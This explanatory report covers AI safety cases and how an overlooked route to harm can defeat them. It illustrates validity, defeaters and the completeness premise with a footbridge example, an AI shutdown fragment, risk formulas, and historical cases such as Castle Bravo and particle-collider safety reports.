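# Overlooked routes to harm and the validity of AI safety cases

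## What is a safety case, and when is it valid?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for regarding a system as safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The system may be a reactor, an aircraft or, more recently, an AI model. Its developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to put the system into service. A reviewer inside or outside the organisation then examines it, and a board or regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things every safety case needs: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which all this holds. As an example of an objective, the paper's sketch for an AI model sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand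 people or more. The conclusion that the whole case is meant to support is called the top-level claim. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The case must explain why passing certain tests and following certain rules makes the system safe, so a record of having done so is not enough.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain, where the nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. A string of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, since a company could follow the rules without working out how its plant might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the idea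 of giving that argument an internal structure to the 1990s. Safety cases have since spread to aviation, defence, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence either way on how well they work, though most practitioners believe in them. Critics have long warned that a bad safety case, a document that exists to be signed and that engineers call "paper safety", gives false comfort.

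Makers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, became interested in safety cases in about 2024. That year the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases one of its research agendas, and its staff have since published sketches and templates for them. Feakins and colleagues count Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers whose safety frameworks (company-wide policies for managing risk) include safety cases. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

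OpenAI moved quickly towards using safety cases in the autumn of 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, it was telling the public in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a process. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every OpenAI research job that runs a model as an agent now needs a link to an approved safety case.

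Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers have adopted much of the safety case beyond its name. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and follows the system until it is scrapped, whereas the AI literature mostly focuses on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that "it did not crash when we tested it" would be a poor substitute. OpenAI's guidelines, by contrast, cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. A rule requiring a safety case also does not establish whether its argument holds.

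### Claims, arguments, evidence and warrants

Suppose a town wants to know whether its old footbridge can take the crowd on a festival day. The top-level claim is that the footbridge is safe for 200 people at a time. The town's engineer splits this into two sub-claims, that the deck will hold the crowd and that the railings will. Her evidence for the deck is a load test in which it held 20 tonnes of sandbags laid across it, more than the 16 tonnes or so that 200 people weigh. Her evidence for the railings is the record of a pull test. The arguments are the inferences from each test to its sub-claim and from the two sub-claims to the top-level claim. Each inference needs a warrant, a stated side-claim that justifies the step. For the load test, the warrant is that a deck which holds 20 tonnes of sandbags will also hold 16 tonnes of people. For the step to the top-level claim, the warrant is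 that the crowd could come to harm only if the deck or the railings failed.

Engineers call this notation claims-arguments-evidence and usually draw it as a tree, with the top-level claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. It uses only a few kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when "the footbridge is safe" is split into claims about the deck and the railings. Evidence incorporation means accepting a claim based on a test. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, as the engineer does when she reasons about sandbags in place of people. A warrant that recurs in many projects is worth working out once and reusing; *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls such reusable templates "theories". For the footbridge, a published standard for load-testing bridges would provide the reusable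 warrant.

Warrants are easy to leave out because they seem too obvious to write down. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented fragment of an AI safety case, based on a template from the UK AI Security Institute. The fragment supports the claim that, if a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims set time limits for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. The limits add up to seven days, but time may pass between one activity and the next, so the conclusion follows only with the warrant that the developer carries them out in sequence and without delay. If the warrant is written down, a reviewer can ask whether it is true of a company that would lose money by acting on it.

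### Valid, sound and plausible

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Hardly any premise in a safety case is beyond doubt, so in practice the premises need support that meets an agreed standard. An argument is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not the conclusion follows or the premises are true. Plausibility depends partly on the audience, and a tired or friendly audience will find more arguments plausible than a hostile one.

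Here is an argument that is valid but unsound:

1. Every footbridge in the county can carry 200 people.
2. This is a footbridge in the county.
3. Therefore, this footbridge can carry 200 people.

Anyone who accepts the premises must also accept the conclusion. But the county also owns a footbridge rated for 50 people, so the claim about every footbridge is false. The conclusion may still be true, but the town has no reason to believe it.

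The next argument is plausible but invalid:

1. The deck will hold the crowd.
2. The railings will hold the crowd.
3. Therefore, the footbridge is safe for the crowd.

Both premises may well be true, but people could still be crushed where the bridge narrows to the stairs, even if the deck and railings are in perfect order. Most readers would miss this gap in the argument. More load tests would not close it, since nothing is wrong with the premises.

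A sound argument for the same bridge might run:

1. The deck will hold any load of up to 20 tonnes.
2. The crowd will weigh no more than 16 tonnes.
3. Therefore, the deck will hold the crowd.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. But the conclusion is now much narrower, because it is about a deck and not about anybody's safety. Making an argument sound often requires narrowing its conclusion in this way.

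The engineer can repair the invalid argument mechanically by adding the warrant as a further premise, namely that if the deck holds and the railings hold, the footbridge is safe for the crowd. The conclusion then follows by two elementary rules of logic. Conjunction introduction joins the separate premises into one ("the deck holds and the railings hold"), and modus ponens derives the conclusion from that joint premise and the if-then statement. Barrett and colleagues follow Bloomfield and Rushby in recommending that a safety case use only these two rules for its deductive steps, because people seldom misapply them.

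This makes validity easy to achieve. Any argument becomes valid once its author adds a premise of the form "if all of the above, then the conclusion", but adding it doesn't make the crush at the stairs any less likely. The doubt now attaches to one written sentence, the completeness premise that the routes to harm under consideration are all the routes there are, and someone has to support that sentence or admit that they cannot. Bloomfield and Rushby even suggest that, during early development, authors fill a known gap with a dummy side-claim that reads "something missing here". This makes the step formally deductive, and the unsupported side-claim stays in the diagram as a reminder of the gap.

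The two rules do not prevent every error of reasoning. A key word may change meaning between levels of the tree, as it would if "hold" meant "not collapse" in the load test and "not bend" in the top-level claim. An argument may also be circular. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a test meant to show that an AI system lacks some ability, whose builders had assumed that AI systems lack it.

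The word "valid" has several meanings in writing about safety cases. The UK defence definition, which Feakins and colleagues quote, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. A logician would call the argument about the county's footbridges valid, but no defence official would accept it. In documents of this sort, "valid" generally means what logicians call sound. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), in its summary of Assurance 2.0, calls an argument valid once the analyst has resolved every specific doubt about it, including doubts about the evidence, which is also closer to soundness. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to specify the scope in which it is valid, meaning the conditions under which it applies. From here on, this report uses "valid" only in the logician's sense.

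### Joining deductive and inductive steps

A deductive step is one whose premises, if true, guarantee its conclusion. An inductive step makes its conclusion probable or credible but does not guarantee it. Every step in the upper part of a safety case can be deductive, but this is rarely possible at the leaves, where claims rest on evidence. For example, the engineer tested the deck on one day in March, which does not logically guarantee how it will perform at the festival in July. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that in current practice many of the higher steps are also inductive, with sub-claims that strongly suggest the claim above them but do not ensure it. They want reasoning that is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

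The standard for combining the two kinds of step is called natural language deductivism. As Barrett and colleagues define it, every deductive step must be logically valid, and every inductive step must pass a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance. Once the evidence for a leaf claim passes the threshold, the claim is treated as true and used in deductive reasoning. The resulting argument has the form of a mathematical proof, but its premises are only reasonable, so its conclusion is only reasonable too.

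The strength of the case then depends on how its evidence is weighed. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures that compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Looking only at how probable the claim is given the evidence can mislead, because the claim may have been probable all along and the evidence may have added nothing. A popular measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, divides the difference between the two likelihoods by their sum. Suppose a strong deck would pass the sandbag test 99% of the time and a weak deck 5% of the time. The weight of the test is then 0.94 divided by 1.04, or about 0.90 on a scale whose maximum is 1. Suppose also that 95% of strong decks and 85% of weak ones would pass a visual inspection for cracks in the paint. The weight of passing that inspection is 0.10 divided by 1.80, or about 0.06, so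 even a long and accurate report of it would be very weak evidence that the deck is strong.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally advise putting numbers on these likelihoods. They think that asking the question and answering with terms like "low" or "high" brings most of the benefit. In one of their examples, about software reliability, a report states that a system passed a certain number of tests. An unreliable system would also pass that many eventually if nobody counted its failures. The claim therefore has to say that the system passed that many tests in a row and that no failures occurred outside that run.

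The weak point of natural language deductivism is the threshold. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 does not set one, so practitioners have to choose it for each system according to how much is at stake. Two teams could therefore apply the same standard to the same evidence and disagree about whether the argument is sound.

Even in a valid argument, the conclusion can warrant less confidence than each premise. When a conclusion needs every one of its premises, the doubts about them accumulate. If the premises are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. If they are not, a cautious estimate adds up the doubts. Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of seven components and found that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. (Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%.) A complete safety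 case has many more components, which raises the confidence needed in each, though separate lines of argument for the same claim could lower it. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### Assurance 2.0 and its three stages

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to turn all this into a working method. It is not yet common practice, and at most two of the same 19 practitioners named it as a way of gaining confidence in a safety case. But it is unusually explicit about what a finished safety argument should look like, which is partly why Barrett and colleagues chose it for their work on frontier AI.

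The method starts with a positive case, which is the tree of claims, arguments, evidence and warrants, built to the standard of natural language deductivism. The next step is to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater.

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. If a survey last autumn found that the deck had begun to give way under 12 tonnes, that rebuts the claim that it will hold 16. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence for the claim. The scale that weighed the sandbags may have been faulty, so that the 20 tonnes were really 14. The deck may still be strong enough, but the test no longer shows it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is accurate.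 The deck did hold 20 tonnes of sandbags, but a crowd walks, sometimes in step, so a test with a still load may be weak evidence that the deck will hold a moving one.

These types of defeater can overlap. In Barrett and colleagues' cyber fragment, the developer has successfully tested its emergency procedure for taking a model offline, and the warrant states that the test was representative of real conditions. A reviewer then produces evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. This rebuts the warrant, and so also undercuts the step from the test to the claim. Some papers use only two types. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper counts both poor evidence and faulty inference as undercutting, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Separating poor evidence from faulty inference is still useful because they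 need different remedies. A faulty scale means the test should be repeated, while the difference between sandbags and walkers calls for a different kind of test.

The people making a safety case must answer every defeater, either by showing that it is unfounded or by changing the system or the argument so that the doubt no longer applies. Until then, the item under attack counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. If every step in the tree is deductive, one open defeater at a leaf suspends the whole conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a separate team build a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

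Somebody with the authority to do so must examine and knowingly accept the residual doubts, which are those that remain at the end. The town might accept that the pull test on the railings is a year old, but it could not accept the crush at the stairs, because a residual doubt has to be minor. If nobody can remove or reduce a serious doubt, Barrett and colleagues state, the case has failed. They also find that Assurance 2.0 contains no procedure for judging how much risk a residual doubt carries, so assessors must again decide for themselves which doubts are minor and which are serious.

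The three stages aim to produce a justification that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible. The people making the case must be sure that they have dealt with every doubt anyone has identified, and that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Indefeasibility does not require certainty, because residual doubts are allowed if someone has examined them and made a conscious decision about them. A case stops being indefeasible when the people making it have left a known doubt unaddressed, or when there may be doubts they do not know about.

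## How does an overlooked route defeat a safety argument?

A safety case is usually an argument by elimination. Its authors list the routes to harm, which are the sequences of events by which the system could cause the harm in question. They then show that something blocks each route and conclude that the system is safe. A route missing from the list can defeat this argument, even if the authors were right about every other route.

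With n routes on the list, the argument runs:

1. Something blocks route 1.
2. Something blocks route 2, and the same goes for every other route up to route n.
3. Therefore, something blocks every route to harm.

This is invalid as it stands. All it takes is one more route, like the crush at the footbridge's stairs.

Adding the completeness premise makes the argument valid:

1. Something blocks each of the routes 1 to n.
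2. Every route to harm is one of the routes 1 to n.
3. Therefore, something blocks every route to harm.

The conclusion now follows. Every route to harm is on the list (the second premise), and something blocks every route on the list (the first premise), so no route to harm is open.

Writing down the second premise is easy, and an engineer who thought about the footbridge for an afternoon can write the same sentence as one who studied it for two years. The doubt now falls on that sentence, which needs evidence to support it. Bloomfield and Rushby value deductive steps because they leave doubts with "nowhere to hide". A reviewer who checks each sentence can find a false premise in the second version of the argument but not in the first, where all the premises are true.

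The completeness premise, that there are no other routes to harm, needs a different kind of evidence from the rest of the argument. A load test supports the claim about the deck, but even a perfect load test is no reason to think that the deck and the railings are the only things to worry about. One overlooked route is enough to refute the premise, and support for it can only come from knowing how the system works and from a record of how hard people looked for other routes.

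Bloomfield and Rushby attach two conditions to any step that goes through a list of hazards or components. The list must be complete, and the claim must "distribute" over its members, meaning that if it is true of each member, it is true of the whole. The footbridge argument could fail the second condition. Suppose the railing posts are bolted to the deck. The deck can hold a crowd that stands still and the railings can hold a crowd that leans, but when a crowd leans on the railings while the deck is already sagging, the bolts pull out. One can also treat this combination as a separate route that the engineer left off her list.

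Even a list of sub-claims written as an illustration can be incomplete. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, three sub-claims support the claim that a software test was sound: the means of judging the results was sound, the procedure was sound, and the software tested was the software that would be used. A side-claim adds that nothing else threatens the test's soundness. Bloomfield and Rushby then say that a properly worked-out theory of testing would probably supply several more sub-claims.

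The completeness premise is stronger than the argument needs, because the system would still be safe if every route missing from the list happened to be blocked too. At the festival, for example, the crowd may be too thin for anyone to be crushed at the stairs the engineer overlooked. An overlooked route therefore removes the safety case's reason for thinking the system safe, but does not prove that the system is unsafe.

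### The seven-day example

Incomplete lists can occur anywhere in a safety case, since every step that splits a claim into parts depends on having found all the parts. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for reviewers therefore suggests adding several "completeness claims" as one example of how to guard against invalid steps. Their invented fragment about taking an AI model offline within seven days has this problem on a small scale, because it lists the stages of a process and could leave some of the time unaccounted for.

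The fragment has three sub-claims. Monitoring detects any new type of cyberattack within one day. Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection. They take the model offline within one day of the safety case's top-level claim becoming false. These limits add up to seven days, so the sub-claims seem to guarantee the total.

The staff's five days run from the moment of detection, so any delay in starting uses up part of that time. In practice, the last day starts only when somebody with authority declares that the top-level claim is false. Suppose monitoring detects an attack on day one and the staff finish the update on day six, just before a long weekend. The executive who has to read it does so three days later, and the technicians then take the model offline within a day. Everyone has kept to their limit and all three sub-claims are true, but the model was online for ten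 days.

The sub-claims establish only that the process takes at most seven days plus any time between the stages. The conclusion follows from adding the warrant that the developer carries out the stages in sequence and without delay, which means this extra time is zero. The developer could instead add the executive's decision as a fourth stage, allow two days for it, and promise nine days in total. That would be more honest, but the argument would still need a warrant that nothing comes between the four stages. Adding an overlooked item to the list changes the list that the completeness premise covers, but it never removes the need for that premise.

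There are reasons to doubt that a company would act promptly. Barrett and colleagues had language models play an expert panel and estimate how likely various doubts about a cyber safety case were to be valid. One doubt was that developers have an incentive not to shut their systems down. The models' average estimate for it over ten runs was 67%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The estimates were similar each time, but that is not evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues expect more work on the case to reduce or remove most of these doubts.

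### How small doubts add up

When a conclusion needs all its premises, multiplying the confidence in each gives the right result only if the premises are independent. The more cautious method, adding up the doubts, works even if they are not, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. It gives a lower bound on the confidence, which is exact when no two of the doubts could be true together. (Barrett and colleagues give independence as the condition, which is a slip, but the bound holds either way.)

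The seven-day fragment has seven components: three pieces of evidence, one for each sub-claim; three warrants for relying on that evidence; and the warrant about delay. Barrett and colleagues first assume, for illustration, that the evidence gives 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three sub-claims, which multiply to 43%. Including the four warrants, the components authors are most likely to leave out, roughly halves the product to 20%. By the cautious method, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the fragment supports no confidence at all.

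If all seven components have the same confidence p, each needs about 99.3% for an overall confidence of 95%. The product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, which gives 99.27%, and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, which gives 99.29%. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues think even the figure for seven components would be extremely hard to reach, because so much depends on human behaviour and because there are gaps in the understanding of frontier AI.

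These figures spread the doubt evenly, which is the most favorable assumption. If instead six components were 99.9% certain and the seventh, a completeness premise, warranted only 80% confidence, the product would be 79.5%. Removing all doubt about the other six would add only half a percentage point. Deleting the completeness premise from the diagram would raise the calculated confidence to 99.4%, because omitting a premise from the multiplication has the same effect as treating it as certain.

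Barrett and colleagues give several reasons to doubt such results. The components are unlikely to be independent, since monitoring, updating and shutdown may all depend on the same budget and people. The methods also assume that every component is necessary, so the result does not improve when a second argument could support the same claim if the first failed. Every additional claim lowers the result, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the values by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues find these adjustments ad hoc and subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the absolute numbers mean little and are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument.

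These objections mean that nobody should treat 99.3% as a pass mark, but they do not affect the point about the weakest premise. No matter how the premises depend on one another, the chance that all of them are true cannot exceed the chance that the least certain one is true. Unless a separate argument supports the same conclusion, the whole case can give no more confidence than we have in the list of routes.

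### The chance of harm when the argument may be wrong

A safety case that deserves 80% confidence does not imply a 20% chance of harm, because the system may be safe for reasons the case does not mention. Getting from doubts about an argument to a chance of harm takes one more step. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) supply this step for reports on catastrophic risks. They point out that when such a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. That estimate cannot include the possibility that the report itself is mistaken.

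Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens, and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so X can happen in two ways that exclude each other:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one of them times the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

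The vertical bar means "given that". A report supplies P(X|A), but the reader wants P(X). Even if the report claims that the catastrophe is impossible, so that P(X|A) is zero, the second term remains.

Take the footbridge again, with invented numbers. The engineer works out that the routes on her list, failure of the deck and failure of the railings, carry a total risk of one in 10,000 that somebody is badly hurt at the festival. There is a 5% chance that her list is incomplete. If it is, there is a 2% chance that somebody is badly hurt, since most overlooked routes would come to nothing on the day. To keep things simple, assume that nothing else is wrong with her argument. Then:

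P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 = 0.001095

This is about one in 900, roughly eleven times the engineer's figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the second term. The table shows what the town would gain by improving one number while the others stay the same.

| Change | Chance of harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 913 | – |
| Halve the risk from the listed routes | 1 in 955 | 4% |
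| Remove the risk from the listed routes entirely | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Halve the chance that the list is incomplete | 1 in 1,674 | 45% |
| Halve the chance of harm if the list is incomplete | 1 in 1,681 | 46% |

The engineer could spend the whole budget on stronger railings and hardly change the result, but might achieve more by walking across the bridge for an afternoon and asking what else could go wrong.

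Ord and colleagues use a more extreme example. They keep the report's estimate of one in a billion, but assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. This correction matters only when the original estimate is very small and the stakes are high. If an argument puts a risk at 10%, the same allowance for error would barely change the estimate. An extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention when the harm is a billion deaths, but not when it is a house fire.

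### The numbers nobody can measure

In the footbridge example, an engineer can estimate only the 1-in-10,000 figure by testing. Nobody knows how to measure the other two numbers.

Error rates in other kinds of work give a rough idea of how likely an argument is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. They treat this as a minimum, since a paper can contain a serious error and never be retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on it. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These rates suggest that one in a billion is far too low for the chance of a flaw, but they cover mistakes of every kind,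 many of them slips of arithmetic. They don't measure how often a list of routes leaves out something important. Measuring that would require a large collection of old safety cases with a record of what went wrong afterwards.

The chance of harm given that the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, because one would have to know how dangerous a route is without knowing what the route is. Ord and colleagues call this chance the most difficult part of the formula and think few people would dispute that "we really have very little idea" of its value.

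Running the calculation backwards shows how low the unknown numbers would have to be. Neither term of the formula can be negative, so P(X) is at least P(X|not A) × P(not A). Suppose the town will tolerate a risk of one in 5,000. If the list has a 5% chance of being incomplete, the chance of harm in that event must be no more than 0.4%, and the engineer can be asked why anyone should believe it is that low.

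Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. When their paper appeared in 2008, the world's population was about 6.5 billion. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a serious error in the safety argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster given an error, would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They stress that the numbers are illustrative, but say that somebody would have to argue for a value that low, and the collider's safety report contained no such argument.

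*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers the same problem in law, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. Suppose the physics behind this figure had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and that if it was wrong, the chance of disaster was one in a million. Together these would contribute a probability of 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge would then learn very little from Mangano's figure about whether the experiment is safe, however carefully physicists had calculated it.

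Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error in the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than estimated. But when the estimate is already close to zero, the risk can be almost no lower, so nearly any value for the chance of harm given an error will raise the total.

Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but is less helpful for a powerful new technology, where some mechanisms of harm are plausible and the list of them may be incomplete.

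Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to themselves. If there were a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at their word, the estimate in their example would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶. That is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Castle Bravo

According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can be unsound because its theory is wrong, because the model built from that theory is too crude or too narrow, or because somebody made a mistake in the calculations. An overlooked route will usually be an error in the model, where somebody decided what to include, but sometimes the theory is at fault. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet, so no colleague could have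 told him to add it.

Ord and colleagues' most dramatic example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The predicted yield was 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They say the designers at Los Alamos understood the theory but neglected a reaction of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and that this reaction supplied most of the energy. Many histories give the same explanation. On this account, Castle Bravo would be a nearly perfect case of an overlooked route, because some of the best physicists in the world missed a single reaction.

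Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, and their calculations with modern computer codes indicate that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. At their request, a colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, ran that laboratory's own codes on the problem and got similar results. The paper doesn't show these calculations, so outsiders have to take them partly on trust, but agreement between two laboratories is stronger evidence than a story that historians have repeated from one another.

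The bomb turned out about twice as powerful as expected, but an overlooked lithium-7 reaction may not be the reason. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the fault may lie in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme conditions, and they admit that the real reason may never be fully understood. The lithium-7 explanation is plausible, because scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Between March and July 1954, their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, grew more than sixfold. But this does not establish that the missing reaction caused the extra power. The test is still good evidence that experts can be badly wrong about a dangerous experiment in a hard science, though no longer that leaving out one reaction was the cause.

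The high yield also did less to cause the harm than the usual story suggests. Fallout reached several inhabited atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by a US defence agency, argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on yield. The planners had considered fallout, and their rules required that there be no inhabited islands in the sector where they expected it, but they were wrong to think that they had blocked this route to harm.

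The planners did allow for being wrong about the yield. The task force's scientific staff had asked the designers to calculate the highest possible yield. Eleven days before the test, they received a figure of about 15 megatons, and a much lower one for the most likely yield. Their policy was to protect equipment against the most likely yield but people against the highest. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher limit of his own to set the distances for aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths. Ogle's limit worked without his needing to know which reaction or equation the designers had got wrong.

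### A gap in a collider's safety report

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, is a better documented example of an overlooked weakness. One fear was that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it had converted the whole Earth. The safety report relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. Physicists calculated from the survival of the stars that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

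Ord and colleagues note that the calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the calculation produced. The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were destroyed all the time, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had survived and would see the same reassuring record. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe all along.

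The later report on the Large Hadron Collider guarded against such gaps with a three-part argument that fails only if all three parts fail. It first argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If black holes were stable instead, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and other bodies without destroying them. If they were stable and also lost their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

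How much this helps depends on whether the parts could fail for the same reason. If each of three parts has a 1% chance of being wrong and the chances are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a million. If they can only be wrong because of the same mistaken assumption, the chance that all three are wrong is still 1%.

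## Why do authors miss routes to harm, and which methods find more?

Anyone who signs a completeness premise is judging whether the safety case has left out any routes to harm. People are bad at this kind of judgement, and experience helps less than one would hope.

### Out of sight, out of mind

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people read fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers use them to estimate how often a reactor will fail. The study used a car that won't start, a failure that everybody understands.

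*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which three groups of college students each received a different tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The second group's tree left out starting system, ignition and mischief, and the third group's left out battery, fuel and other engine problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start were due to each branch. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

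Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the delays under "all other problems" and another 39% under starting, ignition and mischief combined. Students who couldn't see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only about twice the original 7.8% there. Roughly four-fifths of that 39% went to the remaining branches, so the battery and the fuel system looked much more important than they did in the full tree.

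A second study gave the same result, and students who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. If readers of safety cases react the same way, a shortened list of hazards will make the whole system look safer to them. The researchers then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

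The 46.8% figure comes from other students' estimates, not from records of real breakdowns. Perhaps the students with the full tree overestimated mischief because it was listed. The study cannot settle which group was closer to the truth. It does show that people's estimates depend heavily on which problems someone else chose to list, and that including a line for "all other problems" does little to correct this.

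Later researchers have mostly argued about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may find it hard to think of causes that the tree doesn't list (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and file an ignition fault under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity sometimes added to it, so clearer labels alone would not solve the problem.

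*Medicine in words and numbers* reports a related effect in a survey about medical diagnosis. Participants read descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "other". Some participants saw "other" split into named diagnoses. The estimates added up to more than 100% in every version, and by a wider margin when the list was longer. People seem to give a possibility more weight when it is named, which is a reason to name as many as one can.

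People are also too sure of such judgements. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. Slovic and colleagues also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst they need to worry about.

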